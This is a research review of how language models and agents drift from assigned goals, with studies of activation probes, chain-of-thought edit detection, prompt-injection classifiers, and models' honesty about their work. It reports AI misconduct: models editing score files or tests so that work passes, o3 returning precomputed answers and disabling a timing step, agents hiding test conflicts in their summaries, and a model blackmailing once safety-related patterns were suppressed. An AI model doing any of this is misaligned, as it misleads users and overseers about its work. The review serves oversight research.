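GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan less closely late in its runs, but nearly all of its work outside the plan still served the game. That work typically covered features that were approved after the agent wrote the plan. If a user approves a second level halfway through a build, for example, the agent has to depart from its original plan to complete its task. Bai and colleagues therefore conclude that a long run should be judged against its current goal rather than its first plan. For the same reason, a model that correctly reports that it is no longer following its plan isn't necessarily reporting drift.

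Kimi K3's goal retention was lowest in the first quarter, so its lapses do not look like slow forgetting. Many were breaches of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. Excluding such breaches raises its goal retention across all its builds from 96.1% to 99.3%.

These figures are good evidence against wholesale drift in this kind of task, but the reviewers sampled only about 8% of operations, so they could easily have missed short lapses. If ten of an agent's hundred operations in one quarter were irrelevant, a sample of eight would miss all ten about 40% of the time. Psychologists' probes also often miss brief daydreams.

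The reviewers were also imperfect. A second reviewer judged a random fifth of the operations without seeing the first one's labels, and the two agreed on goal retention in 92.3% of cases. However, two reviewers who call almost everything aligned will agree most of the time by chance. Bai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.443, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 86% agreement. Both reviewers were language models, so they may also share blind spots.

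Comparing an agent with a plan can also mislead because "drift" covers at least two failures, as Arjmandi (2026) argues in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*. An agent may lose the goal altogether, or it may keep the goal but act on the wrong object. Arjmandi built a game-playing agent whose goals were stored in a program outside the language model. The agent never abandoned its reference plan while that program was running, but did so at essentially every step when it was switched off. It never aimed at the wrong object in either condition.

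The distinction is sensible, and a single drift score would hide it, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The main result comes from one game, and only two of the three runs without the goal program produced a usable score. No agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 valid runs. In the runs without the goal program, Arjmandi's software also worked out the reference plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, so an agent that departed from the plan hadn't forgotten it.

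### What a model writes

A model's reasoning can drift even when the model takes no action, such as buying a stock or running a command. The chain of thought is the obvious record of such cases, and in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find the point where it goes wrong. They define reasoning drift as a failure in which a model gets locked into flawed patterns of reasoning. This definition is narrower than leaving the assigned question because the model has to get stuck, but broader because it may be stuck on the right question.

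According to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes, the detection method starts with a collection of solutions to mathematics problems in which the model continued 100 times from each step. These repeated continuations show how much the answer depends on a single step. Early in a solution, over 47% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The share dropped considerably later on, when the solution's course was largely settled.

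A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) then gave each step one of eight roles, such as setting up the problem, planning, computing, dealing with uncertainty or checking. This let the researchers compare the sequences of roles that led to right and wrong answers. Failed solutions tended to go from the question to a plan without setting up the problem, and to leave out steps that dealt with uncertainty. When they failed, a Llama model tended to repeat the same kind of step, while a Qwen model jumped between stages and fell back to earlier ones.

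To detect drift as it happens, the researchers averaged the model's activations from good and bad examples separately for each move from one role to another. They then compared the activations at the current token with both averages, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the current activations are closer to the bad average, their similarity to it is the drift score. Otherwise the score is zero. For example, a token with a similarity of 0.6 to the bad average and 0.5 to the good one scores 0.6.

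When the score is above zero, the method nudges the activations towards the good examples. According to the same summary, this raised one 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The improvement suggests that the score reflects something that affects whether the model answers correctly.

Zhang and colleagues' score could help predict that a solution is likely to fail, but it may not detect whether the model has drifted from the question. A model could misread a problem about area as one about perimeter, then set it up, plan, compute and check without a single suspicious transition. Conversely, a model that returns to an earlier stage may have just caught its own mistake. To record drift from the question, someone has to judge whether each passage still bears on what the user asked.

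An outside reader, whether a person or another model, can judge whether the reasoning has drifted, but will sometimes be wrong. Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by inserting an off-topic passage into the chain of thought themselves, since they then know where the drift begins. However, the model did not write that passage and may treat it differently from its own text.

Mistakes already in the text can also affect what a model writes next, much as GPT-4o-mini's trades affected the models that took over from it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left failed attempts at a problem in the context of 11 models across eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones. The researchers measured this similarity by tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one branching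 structure into another. A method like this can show that reasoning came from an earlier mistake even when the wording is different.

All of these methods depend on what the model writes down. If a model drifts without writing about it, its chain of thought will show no sign of the drift.

### What the activations hold

One way to look for drift is to train a classifier on the model's activations rather than its text. Suppose an assistant is asked to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. The experimenter saves the activations after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads the page, then takes the difference. Given enough pages with and without hidden instructions, a classifier can learn which differences indicate that a rival task has entered the context. It can then check new pages before the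 model acts, without asking the model anything.

What the classifier detects depends on its training examples. A model can read a hidden instruction and represent it clearly but still ignore it, so a classifier trained to detect such instructions might report drift where there is none. It might also miss an agent that drifts gradually over 200 steps without any hidden instruction. Training it on naturally drifted runs would fix the mismatch, but someone would first have to label those runs from their actions or text, and the classifier would learn any systematic mistakes in the labels.

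Jack Lindsey asked models to write a set sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word while writing or not to think about it. This avoids the labelling problem because the experimenter chooses the off-topic thought in advance. The models' activations matched the word's pattern more closely when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a similar test at Anthropic with a method that can also bring up words the experimenter didn't choose. A network processes text in successive layers, and each layer updates the activations. A small nudge to the activations at a middle layer carries through the rest of the network and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measured such effects over a thousand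 prompts and averaged them:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h(final) is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The fraction is the rate at which h(final) changes as h(layer) changes. Multiplying a new set of activations by J, then applying the model's usual last step for scoring words, produces a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say in general. A word can rank high even if the model never says it in this text. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and call the part of the activations it picks out the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

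In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." When the model was midway through "crookedly", the lens's top word at several layers was "orange", and words such as "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In the last layers, it switched to the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write. Nothing about fruit or arithmetic appeared in the copied text.

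Across many such trials, the chosen concept almost never appeared when the model had no instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and less often, but well above zero, when the model was told to ignore it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, compares this to people who are told not to think of a white bear. Words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside the forbidden concept. They might be a sign that part of the network detects the lapse, or they might be words that commonly follow a failed attempt in human writing.

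The lens has also picked up unspoken content in more realistic work. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space. The activations matched the action, but an auditor could have found the cheating from the edited file alone, and the lens adds the most when the output shows no sign of a problem.

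The copying test is the closest counterpart to a wandering mind because the model keeps writing the correct sentence while its activations represent oranges or arithmetic, much as a distracted reader's eyes keep moving down the page. Psychologists study this split between outward performance and inner content. An agent that buys the wrong stock or a chain of thought that rambles doesn't show the split, because the drift is already visible in what the model does or writes.

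This only partly resembles mind wandering, because the model had been told to think about fruit. It was doing both parts of its task, like a person who does sums while washing up. When people's minds wander, their attention leaves the task without any instruction, and they usually do the task worse. To show drift, an experimenter would have to find unrelated content that arose without instruction during a long task, and ideally show that the model did worse work when it appeared.

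Finding such content would be harder than finding the oranges, because nobody knows in advance what a drifting model will be "thinking" about. In the copying test, the researchers knew which word to look for, and they counted a trial as a success if that word ranked first at any layer and any position in the text. Someone reading thousands of ranked lists from a long run will almost certainly find a few words that seem off-topic. To test for drift fairly, researchers would have to define "off-topic" before reading the lists and try the definition on runs that had not drifted.

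Single words are also ambiguous. If "emissions" appeared in the J-space of an agent pursuing profit, the agent might be starting to favour green stocks or reminding itself to ignore them. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could make it appear in the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The trading simulation includes complaints about pollution every quarter, so the word might appear all the time.

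Intervening on a pattern can help show what it does. In an earlier safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. It never blackmailed the executive. When Anthropic suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes did, which suggests that they had affected its behaviour. An experimenter could likewise suppress a supposed sign of drift and see whether the model returns to the task.

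A model could be drifting even if the lens shows no sign of it, because the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If agents drift mainly by imitating their own earlier replies, as Arike and colleagues suspect, the drift might come from the same kind of automatic processing and barely show up in the J-space.

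Asking the model a question also changes what appears in its J-space. The word "past" never appeared there when the model correctly predicted the next word of a past-tense passage, but it did appear while the model was reading the same passage to say when the events took place. A model told to watch for drift might likewise represent its own drift when it otherwise wouldn't, so a reading taken under that instruction is weak evidence of what happens without it.

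An off-task reading such as "orange" indicates what some of the processing is about, but it doesn't show that the model has noticed a departure from the task. As Anthropic acknowledges, the readings don't establish that the model experiences anything, either. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close parallels with the theory of human conscious access they helped develop, but they also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests.

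A more practical problem with using the lens to score a model's reports is that it works by finding what the model is disposed to say. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model silently choose a sport and then swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported rugby. The lens and the report therefore draw on much of the same information, so we should expect some agreement between them. The lens is most likely to miss the lapses the model can't report, which are the ones that matter most in a test of noticing. Its readings can supplement, but not replace, a record based on actions or on text with a known departure.

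## Do models notice when their written reasoning goes off course?

Language models can usually recognise an irrelevant passage in a chain of thought when asked about it, and they sometimes return to the question without prompting. They are much worse at spotting subtler changes, and they rarely report tampering unless asked. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edit the models' reasoning.

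### Asking models whether someone edited their reasoning

Napa and colleagues tested four models with downloadable weights: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They used 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 30 competition mathematics problems. Their edits to the reasoning ranged from paraphrasing a single step to replacing the whole chain with another model's. Some edits inserted an irrelevant step, which was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

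In the main tests, they edited a random half of the chains and left the rest alone. They warned the model that someone had access to its chain of thought and might or might not have changed it, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. With half the chains intact, accuracy depends on two rates:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of edited chains that the model flags as edited, and the false alarm rate is the share of intact chains that it flags. A model with a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% scores 60%. A model that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

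Most scores were only modestly above 50%, and many did not differ significantly from it. On the science and multiple-choice questions, most models did no better than chance even when half of their reasoning was missing. They did better with the rainforest sentence, and better on the mathematics problems than on the other two sets. The tests could have missed a weak ability, because each model made only one attempt per question. A model has to score about 57% on 200 questions, or about 68% on 30, to be distinguishable from guessing.

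Without the warning, the models scored at chance because they did not comment when a chain had lost its second half or had been written by another model. Both kinds of edit can leave readable reasoning about the right question, so silence about them is weaker evidence about whether models notice drift than silence about an off-topic passage on a rainforest would be.

An earlier informal test by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) had a similar result. According to Napa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. This is mildly encouraging, because drift, unlike a paraphrase, departs from the instructions.

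The models were about as good at detecting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning, not on special knowledge of how they reason. The comparison is fairly coarse, since with 200 questions per score, two scores must differ by about ten percentage points to be statistically significant. Still, a model with a strong sense of its own reasoning should have scored at least somewhat better on its own.

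### Finding the change

In a separate test, the researchers edited every chain, told the models the type of edit, and asked where it was. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-OSS-120B found the inserted rainforest sentence 42.5% of the time and Qwen 89.5%. When the edit was a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

These low scores don't mean that the models are poor at finding faults in general, because a faithful paraphrase contains no mistake and the model has no copy of the original to compare it with. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report that when solutions contained real errors, GPT-OSS-120B located the first mistake in 51% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle.

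When models did find a subtle edit, they used clues in the text. Kimi K2.5 noticed one deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options in order but jumped from G to I. It found a paraphrased step because that step lacked the phrase "This means," which appeared in the analysis of every other option. Any careful reader could have used the same clues, so these successes don't require introspection.

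The most worrying result for drift came when Napa and colleagues replaced the rainforest sentence with one that related to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning before it. Detection fell below 50% for every model, so unless unreadable verdicts lowered the scores, the models flagged intact chains at least as often as edited ones. Real drift is more likely to resemble this edit than the rainforest one, because a drifting model would probably stay close to the topic while answering a slightly different question.

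### How these tests compare with reports of mind wandering

Napa and colleagues did not model their experiment on mind-wandering research, but their conditions partly match the types of report that psychologists collect.

| Condition | Closest type of report | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, and asked after the reasoning is complete | Retrospective | The whole chain is still in the model's context |
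| Warned, and told to flag changes while reasoning | Self-caught | Only a compulsory verdict at the end counts |
| Not warned | None | The model has no instruction to report anything |

No condition interrupts the model partway through, so none produces a true probe-caught report. The required yes-or-no verdict resembles a probe in one respect, because it draws the model's attention to a possibility it might not have considered. But unlike a person recalling a lapse, the model can reread the text.

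The condition in which models had to flag changes while reasoning looks like the best match for self-catching. The researchers gave each model the first half of a chain, edited or not, and told it to point out any suspicious passage as it continued. But they scored only the verdict on the last line, so a model that noticed the rainforest sentence immediately would get the same score as one that noticed it just before answering. The time of a reader's key press, by contrast, shows when the reader noticed.

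Accuracy in this condition was usually similar to or lower than accuracy after the reasoning was complete. Napa and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well inside the chain of thought than in the final answer. If so, a low rate of self-caught reports could partly reflect models failing to report drift they had noticed.

The models that weren't warned about changes in their reasoning may have noticed them without reporting them. Their silence still matters in practice, because most users don't tell a model to watch for such changes.

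The questions in all these conditions are also about tampering, not drift. A model that drifted on its own would be right to say that nobody edited its reasoning. To test whether a model notices drift, researchers have to ask it whether its reasoning still serves the task.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

Some experiments come closer to that question by planting reasoning that is off the task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, used four kinds of unhelpful thought on mathematics, science and coding questions:

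- Uninformative thoughts were rambling filler such as "Hmm, let me think."
- Irrelevant thoughts solved a completely different question, for example one about photosynthesis during an algebra problem.
- Misdirecting thoughts solved a slightly altered version of the question, such as finding p(6) when the question asked for p(8).
- Incorrect thoughts addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer.

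The researchers first showed these thoughts to five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill model, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models a question suited to each kind of thought, such as whether the thought had solved the given question or a different one. Most models recognised uninformative and irrelevant thoughts with high accuracy, and the largest were nearly perfect on irrelevant ones. Misdirecting thoughts were harder to recognise, and all the models had great difficulty with incorrect ones. The scores measure only how often a model recognised unhelpful thoughts, so a model could raise them by calling every thought unhelpful.

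The researchers then planted the same thoughts at the start of each model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Without these thoughts, the models answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on average. Every kind of planted thought reduced their accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original value. A drop that large would take a model from 80% correct to about 6%.

Larger models were no better at recovering from irrelevant thoughts, and did worse when the thoughts were short. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. They found the same tendency in two other model families. The larger models were better at recognising these thoughts but also more likely to continue them.

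Recognising a bad thought is therefore not enough to correct it. The largest models would score highest on a test that only asks them to judge reasoning, but lowest on one that only measures recovery from these short thoughts. However, the researchers asked about relevance in one experiment and measured recovery in another, so the results don't show that a model noticed its mistake and carried on anyway. A model might recognise an irrelevant thought when asked but never check for one while solving a problem. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask the model about its reasoning during the run in which it fails to recover.

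Yang and colleagues gave the models a general instruction to look for and correct errors in their reasoning, but it didn't help much. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 2. A standing instruction to report drift might have just as little effect.

von Recum and colleagues found much better recovery. They took 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models could solve, and in most of their tests changed a single step of the model's own reasoning. The change might be a wrong step, a false fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. They then had the model finish its reasoning eight times and counted it as robust if at least five answers were correct. Most models were robust on nearly all the problems, and larger ones generally did better.

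The difference is probably largely due to how much good reasoning remained. Yang and colleagues started the chain with the bad thought, so the model had no reasoning of its own to return to. Von Recum and colleagues kept the model's earlier reasoning on the right question in place, and their edits did more damage when they came early. They also excluded problems that some models could not solve, which made recovery easier.

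Even so, their models did not always recover. On logic puzzles, the researchers added the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage placed a tenth of the way through the chain. This raised the share of puzzles on which models were robust by about 20 percentage points on average, so without it the models must have failed on at least that share. When the passage came nine-tenths of the way through, the gain was only about 7 points. If earlier on-task reasoning helps a model recover, a long run that drifts near the start may be especially hard to correct. This could also partly explain why some agents continue the drift they inherit from another model.

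### The same mistake in a user's message and in the model's own reply

Whether a model corrects a mistake also depends on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models that had no special training in long reasoning, placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One model gave a long correction when the user said that 1 + 1 was 3, but when the same error was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

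Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but only 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors in a user's message but did not do so in their own text. Part of the gap may instead arise because a user's message calls for a reply, while a reply that already contains an answer may look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

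This result may be compatible with that of Napa and colleagues, whose models detected edits about equally well in their own reasoning and in another model's. Napa and colleagues asked the models directly about edits, whereas Tsui left the models to correct errors without being asked. Models may apply the same ability to anyone's text when asked, but use it less often on their own text when nobody asks. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different types of model.

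Training seems to explain part of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of examples used to train models. The typical example had none in the ordinary collections, but between 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without extra training.

### Does "wait, let me reconsider" count as a self-caught report?

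Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check that" in the middle of a solution. Like a reader's key press, these phrases appear without anyone asking for them at that moment. They would count as reports of drift only if they appeared mainly when the reasoning had strayed from the question and showed that the model had recognised this.

Such phrases usually become more common after a model's reasoning is disturbed. von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence expressed doubt about the reasoning before it. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences did. The share rose just after most kinds of edit, especially irrelevant or misleading ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It fell to about 8% after the chain was paraphrased, because the paraphrase removed many of the original expressions of doubt and the model continued in the same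 confident style. How much doubt a model expresses therefore depends on the style of the preceding text as well as on whether anything is wrong.

Many of these phrases are also false alarms. After a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. But some of its other remarks were much more specific. When a passage on the American Civil War appeared in its algebra, it wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and added "Let me refocus." When the opening of an unrelated chain of thought about machine learning appeared in its reasoning, it continued on that subject briefly and then wrote "Wait, I think I went a bit off track there." This is very close to a self-caught report, although the model had not been told to make one and had not started the digression itself.

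A phrase such as "wait" can signal reconsideration without showing that the model has noticed drift. Yang and colleagues read 60 reasoning chains in which their 70-billion-parameter model had started from a short irrelevant thought. In 16 of the 30 chains that ended in a correct answer, the model stopped and recognised that it was working on a different question. In nine others, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its final response, and in five it was right by luck. Of the 30 failed chains, 29 also contained at least one moment of reconsideration, but the model was checking details of its work on the wrong question and didn't notice that the question was wrong. Counting each "wait" as a report of drift would have misclassified nearly all the failed chains as successes.

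d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of course on a much larger scale. They trained three small models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way, and collected more than a million chains of thought along the way. They searched these for phrases that might signal a change of course, then had GPT-4o judge whether the model had really switched strategy. Only 6.31% of the chains contained such a switch.

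| Model and task | Chains with a switch | Accuracy without a switch | Accuracy with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| All chains | 6.31% | 29.0% | 6.6% |

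The totals make switches look worse than they were, because about 70% of the switches came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it switched or not. The crossword results are inconsistent. Accuracy was 10 points higher after a switch in one comparison but 6 points lower in another in the same paper, on the same number of chains. The mathematics results are clearer. For all three models, chains with a switch were much less likely to end in a correct answer, and for the smallest model this held even when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

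This doesn't show that switching strategy caused the wrong answers. A model may be more likely to reconsider when its solution is already going badly, in which case even genuine reports of drift would be associated with lower accuracy. Switching strategy also isn't the same as returning to the task, since a model can try two methods for the right question or drop a good method for a bad one. The study is therefore good evidence against treating every visible change of course as a successful self-correction, but it provides little evidence about whether models notice drift.

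Prompting a model to reconsider can improve its answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model attempt each problem again with an added cue that something was wrong and needed another look. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right, but 23,500 right answers became wrong. The cue appeared whether or not the first answer was wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that the model knew which answers needed correcting.

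Some self-checking may have no effect on the answer at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured each step's influence by slightly changing its numbers and seeing how much the model's confidence in its final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

influence = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

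A score near zero means the model would probably have given the same answer whatever that step contained. On one set of mathematics problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, which corresponds to an average change of at most half a percentage point. Some self-checks also had little influence. In one example, a correct check came after altered numbers, but the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

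A remark such as "I'm answering the wrong question" can be accurate even if it influences nothing. But low influence makes it poor evidence of a correction unless the later reasoning returns to the task. The method works by changing numbers, so it may be less informative about a remark that contains none.

### Tests on newer, closed models

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they wrote a visible "thinking" passage at the start of the model's reply. They also planted the opening of an ordinary answer, or a complete earlier reply. They used harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, so that the model would not reject the planted text as harmful. The model had consistently preferred one option, and the planted text argued for the other.

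When asked afterwards whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they appeared. It never flagged text it had written itself. With the most favourable prompting, it detected 95% of planted reasoning. The ordinary test didn't allow the model to reason before answering, so the low figures probably understate what it could detect.

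Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without identifying the planted text. After planted reasoning, it moved away from the planted choice in about 49% of trials, but in roughly half of those it then said that the text was its own. In another 11% of trials, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Correction and reporting clearly did not always occur together, but the model may have returned to indie games because it already preferred them, without noticing the planted text.

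Wang and colleagues replaced replies in existing conversations and tested whether 14 models noticed. When asked to rate the chance that a reply had been replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so at all. These two models are newer and more capable than those in most of the other experiments, but they show the same gap between detecting a change when asked and reporting it unprompted.

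Warning models that someone might plant text made them detect more planted text, but also flag more of their own. Some of the extra detections may therefore have come from a greater tendency to flag any text. A standing instruction to report drift could have the same effect, so researchers would also need to test it in runs without drift.

### How planted text differs from real drift

Planted text can contain clues that real drift does not. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing them changed its answers considerably. Anthropic's models also became much better at detecting planted reasoning when Wang and colleagues had a different model reword it, but no model became consistently better at resisting it. A model that drifts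 by itself writes in its own style and leaves no such tags, so detection rates for planted text may overstate how often models notice real drift.

Whether a model claims work as its own can also depend on how well the work went. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful coding runs than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding runs it saw, including most of its own successful ones. If the test had included no intact runs, these denials would have looked like excellent detection.

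Planted text may also be harder to recover from than gradual drift because the models that Yang and colleagues tested began with someone else's bad thought, whereas a model that drifts gradually has usually already done some on-task reasoning. Their results may therefore overstate how badly a model copes with its own lapses.

Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mathematical and factual errors in a user's message, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could recognise at least some of the errors they had let pass. For the rest, the test doesn't show whether a model failed to notice the error or didn't know enough to recognise it. The errors were also wrong answers, not departures from the question. Yang and colleagues considered checking whether models recover when their undisturbed reasoning goes wrong, but used planted thoughts instead because the points where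 it goes wrong are hard to detect and even to define.

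## Do models admit afterwards that they left the assigned goal?

When asked directly, language models often admit that they departed from what the user wanted. They admit it less reliably in ordinary reports on their work, and some give false explanations for their choices. Most of the evidence comes from models that cheated on coding tasks, not from models that drifted gradually over a long run.

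### Asking a model whether it cheated

In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the evaluation organisation METR, described models that exploited flaws in how programming tasks were scored, a practice called reward hacking. In one example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled a step that the scorer needed to time the program properly.

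METR then asked o3 whether "the above plan or action" matched the user's intentions. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. After reward hacking on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match the user's intentions, so it wasn't answering "no" to every such question.

The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the plan as illegitimate when asked, but not that it had done so while writing the plan. The question drew its attention to the user's intention, which it may not have considered before. All ten answers were about a single plan, so they don't show how often o3 would recognise its other hacks or wrongly condemn an honest solution.

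METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. They added one of four instructions to the prompt for another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or telling it not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the hacking on that task, although METR acknowledges the scenario was somewhat contrived.

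### What agents put in their own reports

Users rarely ask an agent whether it cheated and usually just read its summary of the work. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared such summaries with the agents' reasoning on 20 small coding tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one specification required a function to recognise palindromes regardless of punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama." Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted only when all the tests passed.

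Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes, by editing the test or writing code to satisfy it. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, judged the agents' reasoning and reports, and the researchers counted a finding only if both judges agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the five models that cheated, so it also judged its own episodes, though without seeing which model had produced them. In 97% of the cheating episodes, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. The agents wrote about the conflict during the task without being asked, which fills the gap in METR's evidence. But only 30% of the reports explained the conflict clearly.

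| Model | Cheating episodes, of 120 | Called it a hack or cheating in reasoning | Explained the conflict clearly in report | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 31% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 35% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 42% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 17% | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 57% | 84% | 0% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100% because many reports disclosed the problem only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, mentioned a "calibration expectation" without saying that it broke the specification. Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but always disclosed at least part of the problem, so how often a model cheats doesn't determine how much it conceals. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes.

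Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same tasks to 44 model versions released between March 2025 and October 2026. The models cheated in 64% of episodes, though later versions cheated less often. By the researchers' corrected estimates, the models' reports mentioned the conflict in about 51% of cheating episodes and 83% of honest ones, so users were less likely to learn of it when they most needed to. This gap doesn't show that cheating made the models less open, because the models that cheat least may also report problems most readily.

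Concealment is much rarer in some other tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 coding-agent set-ups on tasks that offered a shortcut but could also be done properly. Most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small Qwen model never hid a failure in 36 runs on impossible tasks. In nine of those runs, its actions alone suggested a false claim of success, but it openly reported that it had changed the test. Researchers therefore have to read the model's report as well as the record of its actions before they accuse it of hiding something.

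False reports are common in everyday work, but many may be honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate case, an agent said it had fixed a database that was missing tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its code discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. It apparently didn't know the fix had failed when it made its first report, so that report was a mistake and not a cover-up.

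Yang, He and colleagues chose such cases because the agent had admitted the problem after a user challenged it, so the cases can't show how often agents admit their mistakes when challenged.

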